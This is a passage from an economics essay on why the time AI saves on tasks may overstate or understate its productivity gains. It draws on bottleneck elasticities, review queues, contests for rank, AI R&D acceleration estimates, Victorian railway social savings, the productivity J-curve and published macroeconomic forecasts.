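With perfect complements, a second fivefold speed-up adds less than 2%, because by then the task takes only about 2% of the day. With an elasticity of one, the second speed-up adds as much as the first. The elasticity therefore matters even more for forecasts about future models than for forecasts about present ones.

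The gain also depends on when $s$ was measured. If the 10% comes from records of AI use, it is the task's share of the day after AI was adopted. The gains for elasticities of zero and two then swap, so perfect complements give the 40% gain. A perfect complement that takes up 10% of the day at five times its old speed must have taken up 36% before, whereas a task with an elasticity of two would have grown from about 2%.

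A forecaster who knows the shares before and after, $s_0$ and $s_1$, can work out the elasticity from

$$\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,\beta^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If a fivefold speed-up cut the task's share from 10% to 5%, the elasticity would be about 0.54 and the gain about 12%. Cunningham warns that assuming a constant elasticity is dangerous when savings are large, so this calculation is better than guessing but not enough on its own.

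The formula also assumes that freed time can move to whatever stage is slow. One person can often arrange this, but it is often impossible in an organisation. Suppose the insurer's analysts draft 30 reports a week, and the only actuary allowed to sign them can sign 32. AI triples the analysts' speed, so they could draft 90. But they can't use their spare hours to sign reports, so the actuary still signs only 32 and output rises by about 7%.

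### Anthropic's revision of January 2026

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used the same kind of formula for Anthropic's forecast of labour productivity growth. Their data were a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Before any corrections, both samples gave the familiar estimate that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. API use covers a narrower set of tasks but has larger speed-ups, and these differences roughly offset each other.

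| Assumption | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1, every task succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Elasticity of 1, allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, every task succeeds | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, allowing for failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5, every task succeeds | 2.2 | 2.6 |

To allow for failure, the researchers had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at each task, and multiplied the logarithm of the speed-up by the success rate, which was about two thirds on Claude.ai. For a fivefold speed-up, this reduces the logarithm only from 1.61 to 1.07. But a worker who tries AI on every task, then redoes the failed third by hand, spends 0.2 + 0.33 = 0.53 of the old time, which gives a logarithm of 0.63. If every task looked like that, the forecast would fall to about 0.7, not 1.2. Appel and colleagues defend their method by assuming that a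 task consists of smaller parts and that workers use AI only on the parts it can do. That is reasonable for an experienced user but less so for somebody who finds out what AI can do by trying it.

Their example of complementary tasks is a teacher who prepares lessons faster but spends as long as ever in the classroom. When tasks are complements, allowing for failure makes little difference (0.9 falls only to 0.8) because the extra speed was already adding little. Nobody has measured the elasticity, so the values of 0.5 and 1.5 are only scenarios. The API figures vary more because API use is concentrated in fewer occupations.

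Appel and colleagues applied the elasticity only to tasks within the same occupation, then combined the occupations using Hulten's theorem. Their forecast therefore accounts for how classroom hours limit the teacher's productivity gains, but not for how the actuary's work might limit the analysts' gains. A forecast that included bottlenecks between occupations could be lower still, or higher if one occupation's work can easily substitute for another's.

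The forecast counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations, and this threshold, given in a footnote, affects the result more than any of these corrections. The researchers chose it because it reproduced their earlier figure of 1.8. Counting every task that appears 15 times or more would have raised the forecast to about 5 points a year. Most rare tasks may be rare because AI isn't much use for them or because few people have tried using it for them, and the data can't show which.

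### When one person's output is another person's reading

A bottleneck limits the benefit of the analyst's extra reports, and crowding can turn it into a loss. Suppose each extra report takes the analyst an hour and goes to eight colleagues, who spend ten minutes each on it. The report takes up two hours and twenty minutes of the insurer's staff time, but the analyst notices only the hour spent writing it, just as drivers who join a busy road overlook the delay they cause others. Any report worth between 60 and 140 minutes of work will therefore seem worth writing but leave the firm worse off.

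Delays can also grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where work arrives at random and each item takes a random time, the average wait from arrival to completion is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of items arriving in a week and $\mu$ the number the reviewer can handle. A reviewer who can handle ten a week and receives eight returns each after half a week on average. At nine and a half a week, the wait is two weeks. Submissions have risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled, for everybody's work and not only for the additional items.

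When one worker produces more, others may have more to check, and the final result may not improve. In the company records that Chen and Stratton studied, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, and each review took longer. If each took 10% longer, for illustration, total review time would rise by 35%. In Wiles and Horton's hiring experiment, the number of job posts rose by 19% but the number of matches did not rise, so hires per post fell by about 16%.

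The theoretical computer science conference STOC had received 1,665 papers by November 2026, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions, according to its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (2026). In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the committee limited authors to five submissions each, published the submissions under their names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. The video requirement makes authors spend some of their own time before they take up a reviewer's.

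The extra papers aren't necessarily worthless just because submissions doubled. AI has solved hard problems in the field, so there may be more results to report, and the new rules may also have changed who submits. The committee also allows reviewers to use AI, so they can handle more papers, but the number of people who can judge a difficult proof did not double in a year.

In science, the work held up is often the researcher's own. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is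 speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, summarises the same study as showing that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

A longer list of hypotheses is less harmful than a longer queue for reviewers, because nobody has to test every hypothesis. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year would rather choose from forty ideas than from twelve, provided it can tell which are promising. So the seven hours may have some value even if the number of experiments stays the same, but they will not produce the proportional increase in discoveries that a forecast based on hours would imply.

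### Contests for rank

Some work pays only if it is better than a competitor's, such as bidding for a contract, applying for a job or preparing for a lawsuit. If one of ten bidders uses AI, that bidder has an advantage, but if all ten use it, still only one wins the contract.

A standard model of such contests, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, shows how completely the saving can disappear. Let $n$ contestants compete for a prize worth $V$ hours of work to each of them, and let each one's chance of winning equal their share of the total effort. If a unit of effort takes $c$ hours, every contestant puts in

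$$x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2 c} \qquad\text{and so spends}\qquad cx = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

hours. The time cost $c$ has dropped out of the second expression. With ten bidders and a contract worth 900 hours, each spends 81 hours on its bid. If AI makes bid-writing three times faster, each produces three times as much bid and still spends 81 hours. The chance of winning stays at one in ten, and the client has three times as much to read.

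Records of AI use would show a threefold speed-up on bids, and an estimate based on Hulten's theorem would count this as a gain in national output, in proportion to bid-writers' wages, even though nobody in the model has gained anything. The bidders would be better off if they agreed to write shorter bids, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

Most real contests are less futile than this. A fuller bid may help the client choose a better builder, and a race to patent a drug can produce the drug sooner. AI could also make the choice worse if a fluent application used to indicate a careful applicant and now anyone can produce one. The saving cancels out fully only if the work produces nothing but a ranking. Nobody seems to have estimated how much paid work is like this, but marketing, sales, litigation and grant applications all include some of it, and AI is quick at all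 four.

### Forty-five times the code

According to Infobae's account of a securities filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 90% of its code in September. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity in its headline, but the figure measures the volume of code, which is the output of one task rather than the final result.

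METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of examining data inside the company and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

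Doubling the pace of research would be remarkable in any other industry, but it is far less than the 45-fold increase in code. The formula for bottlenecks helps to explain the gap. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. The amount of code could also only double, as discussed in relation to Kwa's analysis, because people would have no use for more. A 45-fold increase therefore rules out a strict bottleneck of this kind, unless much of the code is of little use. Code may partly replace other work, for instance when a researcher runs twenty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one, or AI may have sped up the other half as well.

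With an elasticity of one, as in Kwa's central case, 45 times the code would make a researcher √45, or 6.7, times as productive. If AI also uses twice as many lines for the same job, the figure falls to 4.7. Researchers then need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

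$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for research})^{0.45}$$

Raising 4.7 to the power of 0.55 gives 2.4, and raising 6.7 to the same power gives 2.8. Two ordinary bottlenecks are therefore enough to bring 45 down to roughly what METR observed. The agreement is weak evidence, because the exponents are assumptions and a different pair would give a different answer.

Tadepalli's own argument is about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power for training models doesn't explain the acceleration. But a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting that purchase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. The same question of attribution arises for the whole economy when choosing between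 labour productivity and total factor productivity.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, and found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

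Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, since things may have changed in the intervening weeks, or AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The October finding is better evidence about the period it covers because it rests on a measured index, while the November statement comes from an interview. A company also has some reason to sound cautious in a safety report and confident when it is launching products.

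The two companies show that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sensibly treats lines of code changed, experiments and model capability as separate measures of output. Other companies could likewise measure reports drafted, reports approved and policies sold separately.

### Can organisations remove the slow stages?

A firm can relieve a bottleneck once it knows which stage is slow. The insurer could let a second actuary sign reports, have AI check the routine ones first, or stop requiring a signature on small policies. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reports that Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team at Anthropic, said "coding is no longer the bottleneck". A manager who knows that would look next at the other stages. Appel and colleagues cite an argument by Gans and Goldfarb that partial automation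 makes the remaining tasks more valuable and can raise the incomes of the people who do them. Higher pay should draw more workers and inventors to the slow stage.

The gains from speeding up the rest of the work can be large for the same reason that the first gains were small. If tasks are perfect complements, making 10% of the work five times as fast adds 8.7% to output. Doubling the speed of the other 90% alone adds 82%. Doing both adds 113%, more than the two separate gains combined, because the slower work had limited the benefit of the early savings. A forecaster who measured only the first stage and assumed that the bottleneck would last would then be too pessimistic.

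AI research is the best current evidence for this reply. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic estimates that Claude now "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so the automation extends beyond typing code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds.

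Finding new ideas may be a harder stage to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. This early result covers only one technique, and newer models may do better.

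AI companies are also unusually well placed to redesign their work. Their product is digital, they can test most changes within hours or days, and they employ the people who build the tools. By contrast, insurers must answer to a regulator, hospitals must wait weeks for patients to recover, and builders must wait for concrete to set.

Redesign within one firm does nothing about contests between firms. If the insurer automates its bids, its rivals can automate theirs, and a client who uses AI to read the bids gives all the bidders a reason to write for that AI. A rule that binds everyone helps, such as a page limit or the STOC conference's limit of five papers per author.

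## When do time savings understate the benefit?

Bottlenecks and contests reduce the gain from working faster, but time saved can also understate the benefit. A new railway saves twenty minutes for an engineer who already commutes between two towns. It may also let firms in one town hire engineers from the other, and those firms' suppliers and rivals may learn from those engineers. The twenty minutes don't include these benefits to other people.

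### Bringing firms closer together

Firms and workers tend to be more productive near many others, because they have a wider choice of staff, jobs and suppliers and learn from one another. Economists call this *agglomeration*. A faster transport link has some of the same effect as moving two towns closer together. Travellers have no reason to count the benefit to strangers when they decide what a quicker trip is worth, so their value of time omits it.

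Graham (2023) explains in *Potential overlap between agglomeration benefits and other elements of appraisal* that for many years British appraisers counted only the gains to travellers. They argued that there are no other gains in perfectly competitive markets with constant returns to scale. If a faster road cuts a builder's costs and competition forces the builder to charge less, the saving passes to the customers and is not an additional gain.

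Real markets are not like that, so the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A2.1 Wider Economic Impacts Appraisal* (2026) allows for several *wider economic impacts*. *Static clustering* is the gain when firms stay where they are but can reach one another faster, and *dynamic clustering* is the gain when firms and jobs move. Appraisers can include static clustering in an adjusted ratio of benefits to costs, along with extra tax from people who take up work and extra output from firms that face little competition. They can include dynamic clustering only in a more tentative ratio, and only if the scheme meets certain criteria. The department also assumes that any new job near a station has moved there from elsewhere, unless the scheme's promoter has credible evidence otherwise.

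To estimate the gain from clustering, researchers first calculate a place's effective density:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{m_j}{d_{ij}^{\alpha}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the amount of economic activity in place $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its distance from place $i$, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the benefit fades with distance. They then estimate how much productivity rises when effective density rises by 1%. If productivity rose by 0.04%, a railway that raised a city's effective density by 5% would raise its productivity by 0.2%. In a city that produces £50 billion a year, that would be worth £100 million a year.

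Some of that £100 million may already be counted in the appraisal. Dense places often have better transport, so their firms lose less time to travel, and a comparison of dense and sparse places counts that advantage as an effect of density. The department tries to limit the overlap by using straight-line distance to estimate the effect of density, and travel costs only to calculate how much a scheme changes density. Graham thinks some double-counting remains and is unlikely to be eliminated entirely, but that including agglomeration probably gives a better approximation than leaving it out.

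Adding the rise in GDP to the rise in welfare would also count some of the benefit twice. Suppose a faster train leads someone to take a job that pays £100 a day before tax and £75 after, and the time saved is worth £8 a day to them. GDP rises by about £100 a day. But the new commuter gains at most £8, because the job wasn't worth taking when the train was slower, and the government gains £25 in tax, so welfare rises by no more than £33. The rest of the £100 compensates the commuter for lost leisure and the cost of travel.

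The evidence that better transport raises output is fairly good, but it doesn't isolate agglomeration. CEPA's *Transport Investment and Economic Growth Elasticities* (2026) pools 22 studies, mostly of countries' total stock of transport infrastructure, and finds that a 10% increase goes with 0.25% to 0.4% more output. That includes whatever firms produce in the time their staff save on business trips. CEPA's own estimate for Britain is higher, at about 0.7% more regional output for 10% more annual investment, but it mostly reflects the short-run stimulus from construction spending. Frontier Economics' *The Economic Impacts of Transport Interventions* (2024), a review of 34 papers, finds that transport investment goes with higher productivity nearby. Part of the reason may be that more productive firms move in and less productive ones move out, which can raise the area's average productivity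 even if no firm becomes more productive.

AI could similarly benefit people who don't use it. An insurer that works out a good procedure for checking AI-drafted reports cannot easily stop its rivals from copying it, and the time saved by its own analysts doesn't include the rivals' gain. The size of that effect is unknown, and the transport figures can't be used to estimate it.

### Five billion hours on Victorian railways

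Railways are a useful historical test because economists have had a long time to work out what they were worth. Robert Fogel and Albert Fishlow pioneered the usual method in the 1960s. The *social saving* from an innovation is the extra cost of doing everything people now do with it by the old means. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, writes it as

$$\text{social saving} = (P_0 - P_1)\,Q_1$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the old and new costs of a journey and $Q_1$ is the number of journeys people make after the change. Because it uses the new quantity, it overstates the benefit in the same way as METR's uplift on new tasks. If the elasticity of demand is one, the true gain in consumer surplus is 69% of the social saving when the cost halves, and 40% when it falls to a fifth.

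*Time is Money* (Leunig, 2006) used old timetables to calculate how fast passengers travelled by rail in England and Wales. By 1910 trains averaged 28 miles an hour, measured in a straight line between towns. Stagecoaches had averaged 7.8, and most third-class passengers would otherwise have walked, at about 2.5. Making all the rail journeys of 1912 without railways would have taken an extra five billion hours, roughly the annual working time of 1.8 million people. Third-class passengers accounted for 93% of those hours.

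Leunig valued the time that train passengers saved at £155 million, just over 10% of national income. Adding the savings on fares brought the total to 14%. Allowing for journeys that people would not have made without trains reduced it to about 6%, which is a better estimate of what passengers gained.

An earlier historian, Gary Hawke, had valued the time saved at nothing. He reasoned that few Victorian workers could choose their hours, so an hour saved seldom became an hour's work. That is a good reason to leave most of the time out of a forecast of output, but not out of an estimate of welfare. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton noted that canal boats and steamboats in the United States were cheaper than trains, but people overwhelmingly took the train. A calculation based on fares alone would show that passenger railways had made those travellers worse off.

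A witness from the Manchester and Leeds Railroad told Parliament that most of its third-class passengers were handloom weavers, who would otherwise have walked into Manchester once a week. The train saved each weaver at least half a day. In 1865 third-class passengers paid £4.6 million in fares for journeys they could have walked for free, and saved time that Leunig valued at £10.6 million. The national accounts include the fares but not the value of time that passengers took as leisure.

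Even so, a large total gain can amount to slow annual growth. A gain of 14% spread over the 82 years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 is about 0.16% a year. Anthropic's first forecast for AI was 1.8% a year for ten years, which is a larger total gain in about an eighth of the time. Leunig's figure leaves out freight, but it includes leisure, which a forecast of labour productivity does not.

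### What the railways made possible

A social saving counts the lower cost of moving people and goods, but not the gains from what people do because transport is cheaper. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, Fogel found that railways had done little for American agriculture because they were only slightly cheaper than waterways on many popular routes. The economist Paul David objected in 1969 that cheaper transport could also let industries grow to a more efficient size.

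Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate some of what Fogel left out. In their census data from 1860 to 1880, American manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as a sign that factories were too small, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or kept prices high. If a railway brings such a factory $100 of new sales, the factory uses about $80 more of inputs, and the economy gains about $20. In the perfectly competitive economy that Fogel assumed, the extra output would have been worth only what it cost to produce.

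They estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, in addition to the 2.7% Fogel had calculated, which makes the total loss about three times his figure. Another version of the estimate holds each worker's wellbeing constant and assumes a smaller US population, because fewer people immigrate without railways. The loss in that version is 27%, but it reflects a smaller economy rather than poorer workers, so the 5.5% is more relevant to whether a technology makes a given population more productive.

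How much a technology makes possible depends on what limited people before it, so the American result may not apply to Britain, which already had good roads, coaches and coastal shipping. Leunig cites work by Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu, who found that British railways did not cause industry to relocate, because earlier transport had already let firms settle in sensible places.

The same reasoning applies to freed time in an AI forecast. If analysts use saved hours to produce something the market undersupplies, such as insurance for small farms that no insurer had thought worth assessing, the new work is worth more than their wages, but not if customers already have plenty of what they produce.

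### Quality, discovery and unattended work

AI cannot save an analyst more time on a report than the report takes to write, but a more accurate report can be worth far more than that time to the insurer. Suppose a report takes three hours, and 5% of reports miss a flood risk that later costs the insurer £20,000. If AI cuts that share to 3%, each report is worth an average of £400 more, equivalent to ten hours of the analyst's time at £40 an hour. The reports are worth this much more even if the analyst, like the physicians whose reasoning improved with AI, takes slightly longer to produce them.

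Some results cannot realistically be valued in human hours. Mathematicians had been trying since 1939 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. By July 2026 an AI model, Fable, had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify it extremely quickly, but that brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Excellent mathematicians had not found one in decades of work, so it is unclear how long a competent professional would have needed. They might have found it eventually, in which case the benefit is having it sooner, but neither the old-task nor the new-task measure can give a sensible figure for that benefit. The value of the result depends on what mathematicians do with it, which may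 never affect GDP.

Agents that work unattended are a more ordinary example. An insurer could have one check every claims file for fraud overnight. No analyst had time to do this, so the agent saves no one any time. Valuing the work as thousands of saved hours, based on how long it would have taken by hand, would exaggerate the benefit, as it would for other tasks that AI has made cheap. The sensible measure is the value of the fraud it uncovers, minus the cost of running the agent and investigating its false alarms.

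Help that is available at any hour also has a value separate from its speed. Transport economists estimate this value for timetables. In the method Leunig uses, a train that leaves an hour later than the passenger would like is as bad as a journey 35 minutes longer. A 12-hour gap is only as bad as 82 extra minutes, because people find something else to do. An analyst benefits similarly from getting a calculation checked at nine in the evening, instead of when a colleague arrives the next morning, but comparing how long the two checks take would leave out that benefit.

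### Gains at home

Forecasts that weight tasks by wages omit unpaid work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a late-2024 survey in which 34% of Americans had used generative AI outside work, while 26% of those with jobs had used it at work. The study itself uses browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024.

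A simple comparison of households with and without ChatGPT would be misleading, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and browsing job advertisements in the same week. The researchers therefore predicted each household's use of ChatGPT from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that spent more time on sites offering what ChatGPT can do were more likely to adopt it later. The researchers used this prediction to estimate how adoption changed browsing between 2022 and 2024.

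Time on productive activities, such as studying and job hunting, hardly changed, even counting time on ChatGPT. Leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its old level, and its share of all browsing rose by 31 percentage points. People did not seem to use ChatGPT mainly for fun, since productive sites made up 80% of browsing in the half-hours when they used it.

Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, which would cut the time per task by 43% to 64%. They had no record of what households accomplished, so these figures come from a model. When households browse more, they usually spend more time on productive sites too, a pattern the researchers estimated from how local rainfall affects browsing. Total browsing rose, but productive time did not increase as expected, so the researchers infer that people were getting through those tasks faster.

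The inference is plausible but weakly supported. Productive time stayed level, so the extra hours of leisure browsing must have come from something the records don't cover, such as television, sleep or phones. A household that moved its games from a phone to a computer would appear to have gained leisure. The leisure estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1.1 to 18 times the old level. The study is better evidence that ChatGPT changed how people use their computers than of how much time it saved them.

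A gain of this kind adds to welfare, whatever its true size, but it may add only the price of a subscription to GDP.

### The productivity J-curve

Benefits can also come late. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a *productivity J-curve*, in which measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it. This happens because firms have to invest in reorganising to make good use of a new technology, and national accounts leave out much of that investment.

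Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who each produce one unit of output a year. For a year, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign how the firm assesses claims with AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. But the ten have built a new way of working, which has lasting value that statisticians don't record as output. The next year they return to their old jobs, the new procedures take effect, and output rises to 112. Measured productivity rises by 24%. This overstates the year's growth, because part of the increase is a return on the previous year's unrecorded work.

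The best-known precedent is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors around the engine. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

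The larger gain came from *unit drive*, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David showed that the big rise in productivity came only once factories had reorganised in this way. Power stations had opened in the 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

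Passenger railways followed a similar course. In the 1840s companies ran them much like faster stagecoaches for the well-off, and lower fares made up about two-thirds of the social saving. From about 1870 companies offered poorer passengers better carriages, more trains and lower fares, and by the mid-1880s time savings were worth several times as much as savings on fares. Leunig leaves open whether the delay came from weak engines or from managers who were slow to see a new market.

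### How to tell a delayed gain from a missing one

These cases are encouraging for AI, but they can't show that a gain is coming. Plenty of technologies had disappointing early results because they weren't very useful. Early statistics can look the same whether a gain is delayed or absent, so the evidence has to come from inside firms.

If the J-curve is hiding a productivity gain, firms must be making investments that go unrecorded. Hiding a 1.8% rise in productivity in one year would require unrecorded investment to grow by roughly 1.8% of output that year. Hiding the same rise three years running would require it to reach more than 5% of output. Researchers could check for this investment with surveys of how many paid hours go into redesigning procedures, training staff and adapting software. In Korea, about half of workers had used AI but fewer than a tenth of firms had adopted it, so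 there was probably too little reorganisation to hide much of a gain. The gain there could still come later, but only if firms begin to reorganise.

Comparing firms would test more decisively whether reorganisation matters. If it does, insurers that redesigned their claims process three years ago should be pulling ahead of those that bought the same AI tools and changed nothing, just as factories that gave each machine its own electric motor pulled ahead of those that kept their central drive shafts. Firms that redesign may be better managed anyway, so researchers would need to compare each firm's growth before and after the redesign, or find firms that had to redesign at different times for reasons unrelated to how well they were managed. If firms that reorganised years ago are still no more productive than the rest, delay becomes a weak explanation for missing productivity gains.

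New firms are another test, because they have no old procedures to replace. An insurer founded in 2026 can build its claims process around AI from the start, so it should reach the rising part of the curve early. High share prices are less informative, because they may reflect investors' hopes for AI rather than valuable procedures that accountants don't record.

It would help if forecasters who expect a delay also said how long it should last and which firms should benefit first, because a prediction that the gains will come eventually can't be proved wrong. For example, they could predict that insurers will handle a fifth more claims per working hour within three years of a redesign, with no more errors.

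## What should a forecast of AI's economic impact do with time savings?

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's first forecast amounts to 1.1% a year, about 17 times Acemoglu's annual rate, although both calculations use Hulten's theorem. Most of the gap comes from the saving per task, which, as it enters the formula, is about six times as large in Anthropic's calculation. The tasks in that calculation also fill about 2.4 times as much working time, and the rest of the gap comes from a difference in labour's share of costs.

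### Published forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and assumed that firms would find it worth using for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments on writing and customer service suggested that AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of the total cost of the tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an overall cost saving of 0.66%. Acemoglu then cut this to 0.53% because the experiments covered easy tasks and AI might help less with hard ones. Later forecasters have kept the method, but the inputs are now mainly of historical interest because the models in those experiments are so old.

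The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) applied the same calculation with larger inputs. It assumed a saving of about 30% on affected tasks. In its slower case, AI could affect about 35% of work and firms would adopt it for 23% of that, which gives a gain of 0.35 × 0.23 × 0.30, or 2.4%, over ten years. Raising the two shares to 50% and 40% gives 6%. The paper estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.4 to 0.9 to growth in labour productivity.

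A sequel on the G7 countries by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), raised the top of the range for labour productivity to 1.3 points in the most exposed countries. They adapted Acemoglu's framework to individual sectors and considered slow, medium and fast adoption. In 2026 they added international trade in *AI meets trade*, whose central scenario has AI adding between 0.1 and 0.95 points a year to real income per person, depending on the country. A country can gain when AI makes its imports cheaper and lose when foreign competitors adopt AI faster, according to SUERF's *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*. The time saved by a country's own workers does not measure either effect.

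The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, is much more cautious. In January, CBO (2026) listed generative AI as one of several supports for growth in 2027 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that CBO's February outlook put output 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute this to AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth outside farming and government. They also consider scenarios in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year. The smaller addition would raise GDP by about 5% after a decade, partly because faster TFP growth encourages firms to invest. They offer the scenarios as illustrations and decline to assign them probabilities.

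| Forecast | Work affected and adoption | Saving on that work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% of work, with 23% of that adopted in ten years | 27% of labour cost | TFP up by at most 0.66% in total |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 35% to 50% of work, with 23% to 40% of that adopted | About 30% | TFP up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Varies by sector, with slow, medium or fast adoption | Taken from studies of tasks | Labour productivity up 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in highly exposed countries |
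| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Varies by sector and country, with trade | Taken from studies of tasks | Real income per person up 0.1 to 0.95 points a year |
| CBO, February 2026 | One adjustment to TFP growth | One adjustment to TFP growth | TFP up 0.1 points a year |
| Dynan and colleagues | Growth rates chosen as illustrations | Growth rates chosen as illustrations | TFP up a further 0.5 or 1 point a year |

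The last column mixes three measures, so readers can't rank the forecasts by their headline numbers. Acemoglu and the OECD assume that freed labour goes straight back to work at its market value, as models of this kind normally do. Dynan and colleagues say more about people's time. In one of their scenarios, many workers lose their jobs, but GDP holds up because those still employed supply more labour, perhaps by working longer hours. They also mention, but do not analyse, a future in which productivity rises and many people choose more leisure.

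### A corrected calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the corrections combine. Suppose people use AI during 40% of all working hours, and it cuts the time needed for the tasks done in those hours by 30%, not counting time spent checking the output.

| Factor | Value | What remains, as a share of all working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which people use AI | 40% | 40% |
| Gross time saving | 30% | 12% |
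| Share left after instructing, checking and correcting | 70% | 8.4% |
| Share of the freed time that goes into work | 50% | 4.2% |
| Value of that work compared with average work | 60% | 2.5% |

A gross time saving of 12% becomes a 2.5% gain in output. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth, which is more than CBO expects but less than the bottom of the OECD's first range for labour productivity.

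A forecast of labour productivity also depends on what people do with the half of the freed time that they don't spend working. If they rest at their desks, recorded hours stay the same and labour productivity rises by 2.5%. If they go home and their employers record the shorter day, total hours fall by 4.2% and labour productivity rises by 7.0%. GDP rises by 2.5% in both cases, but the labour productivity forecast could be out by a factor of nearly three because of how employers record hours.

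The next table changes one factor at a time. The ranges are judgements, loosely based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Factor | Low value | Gain in output | High value | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
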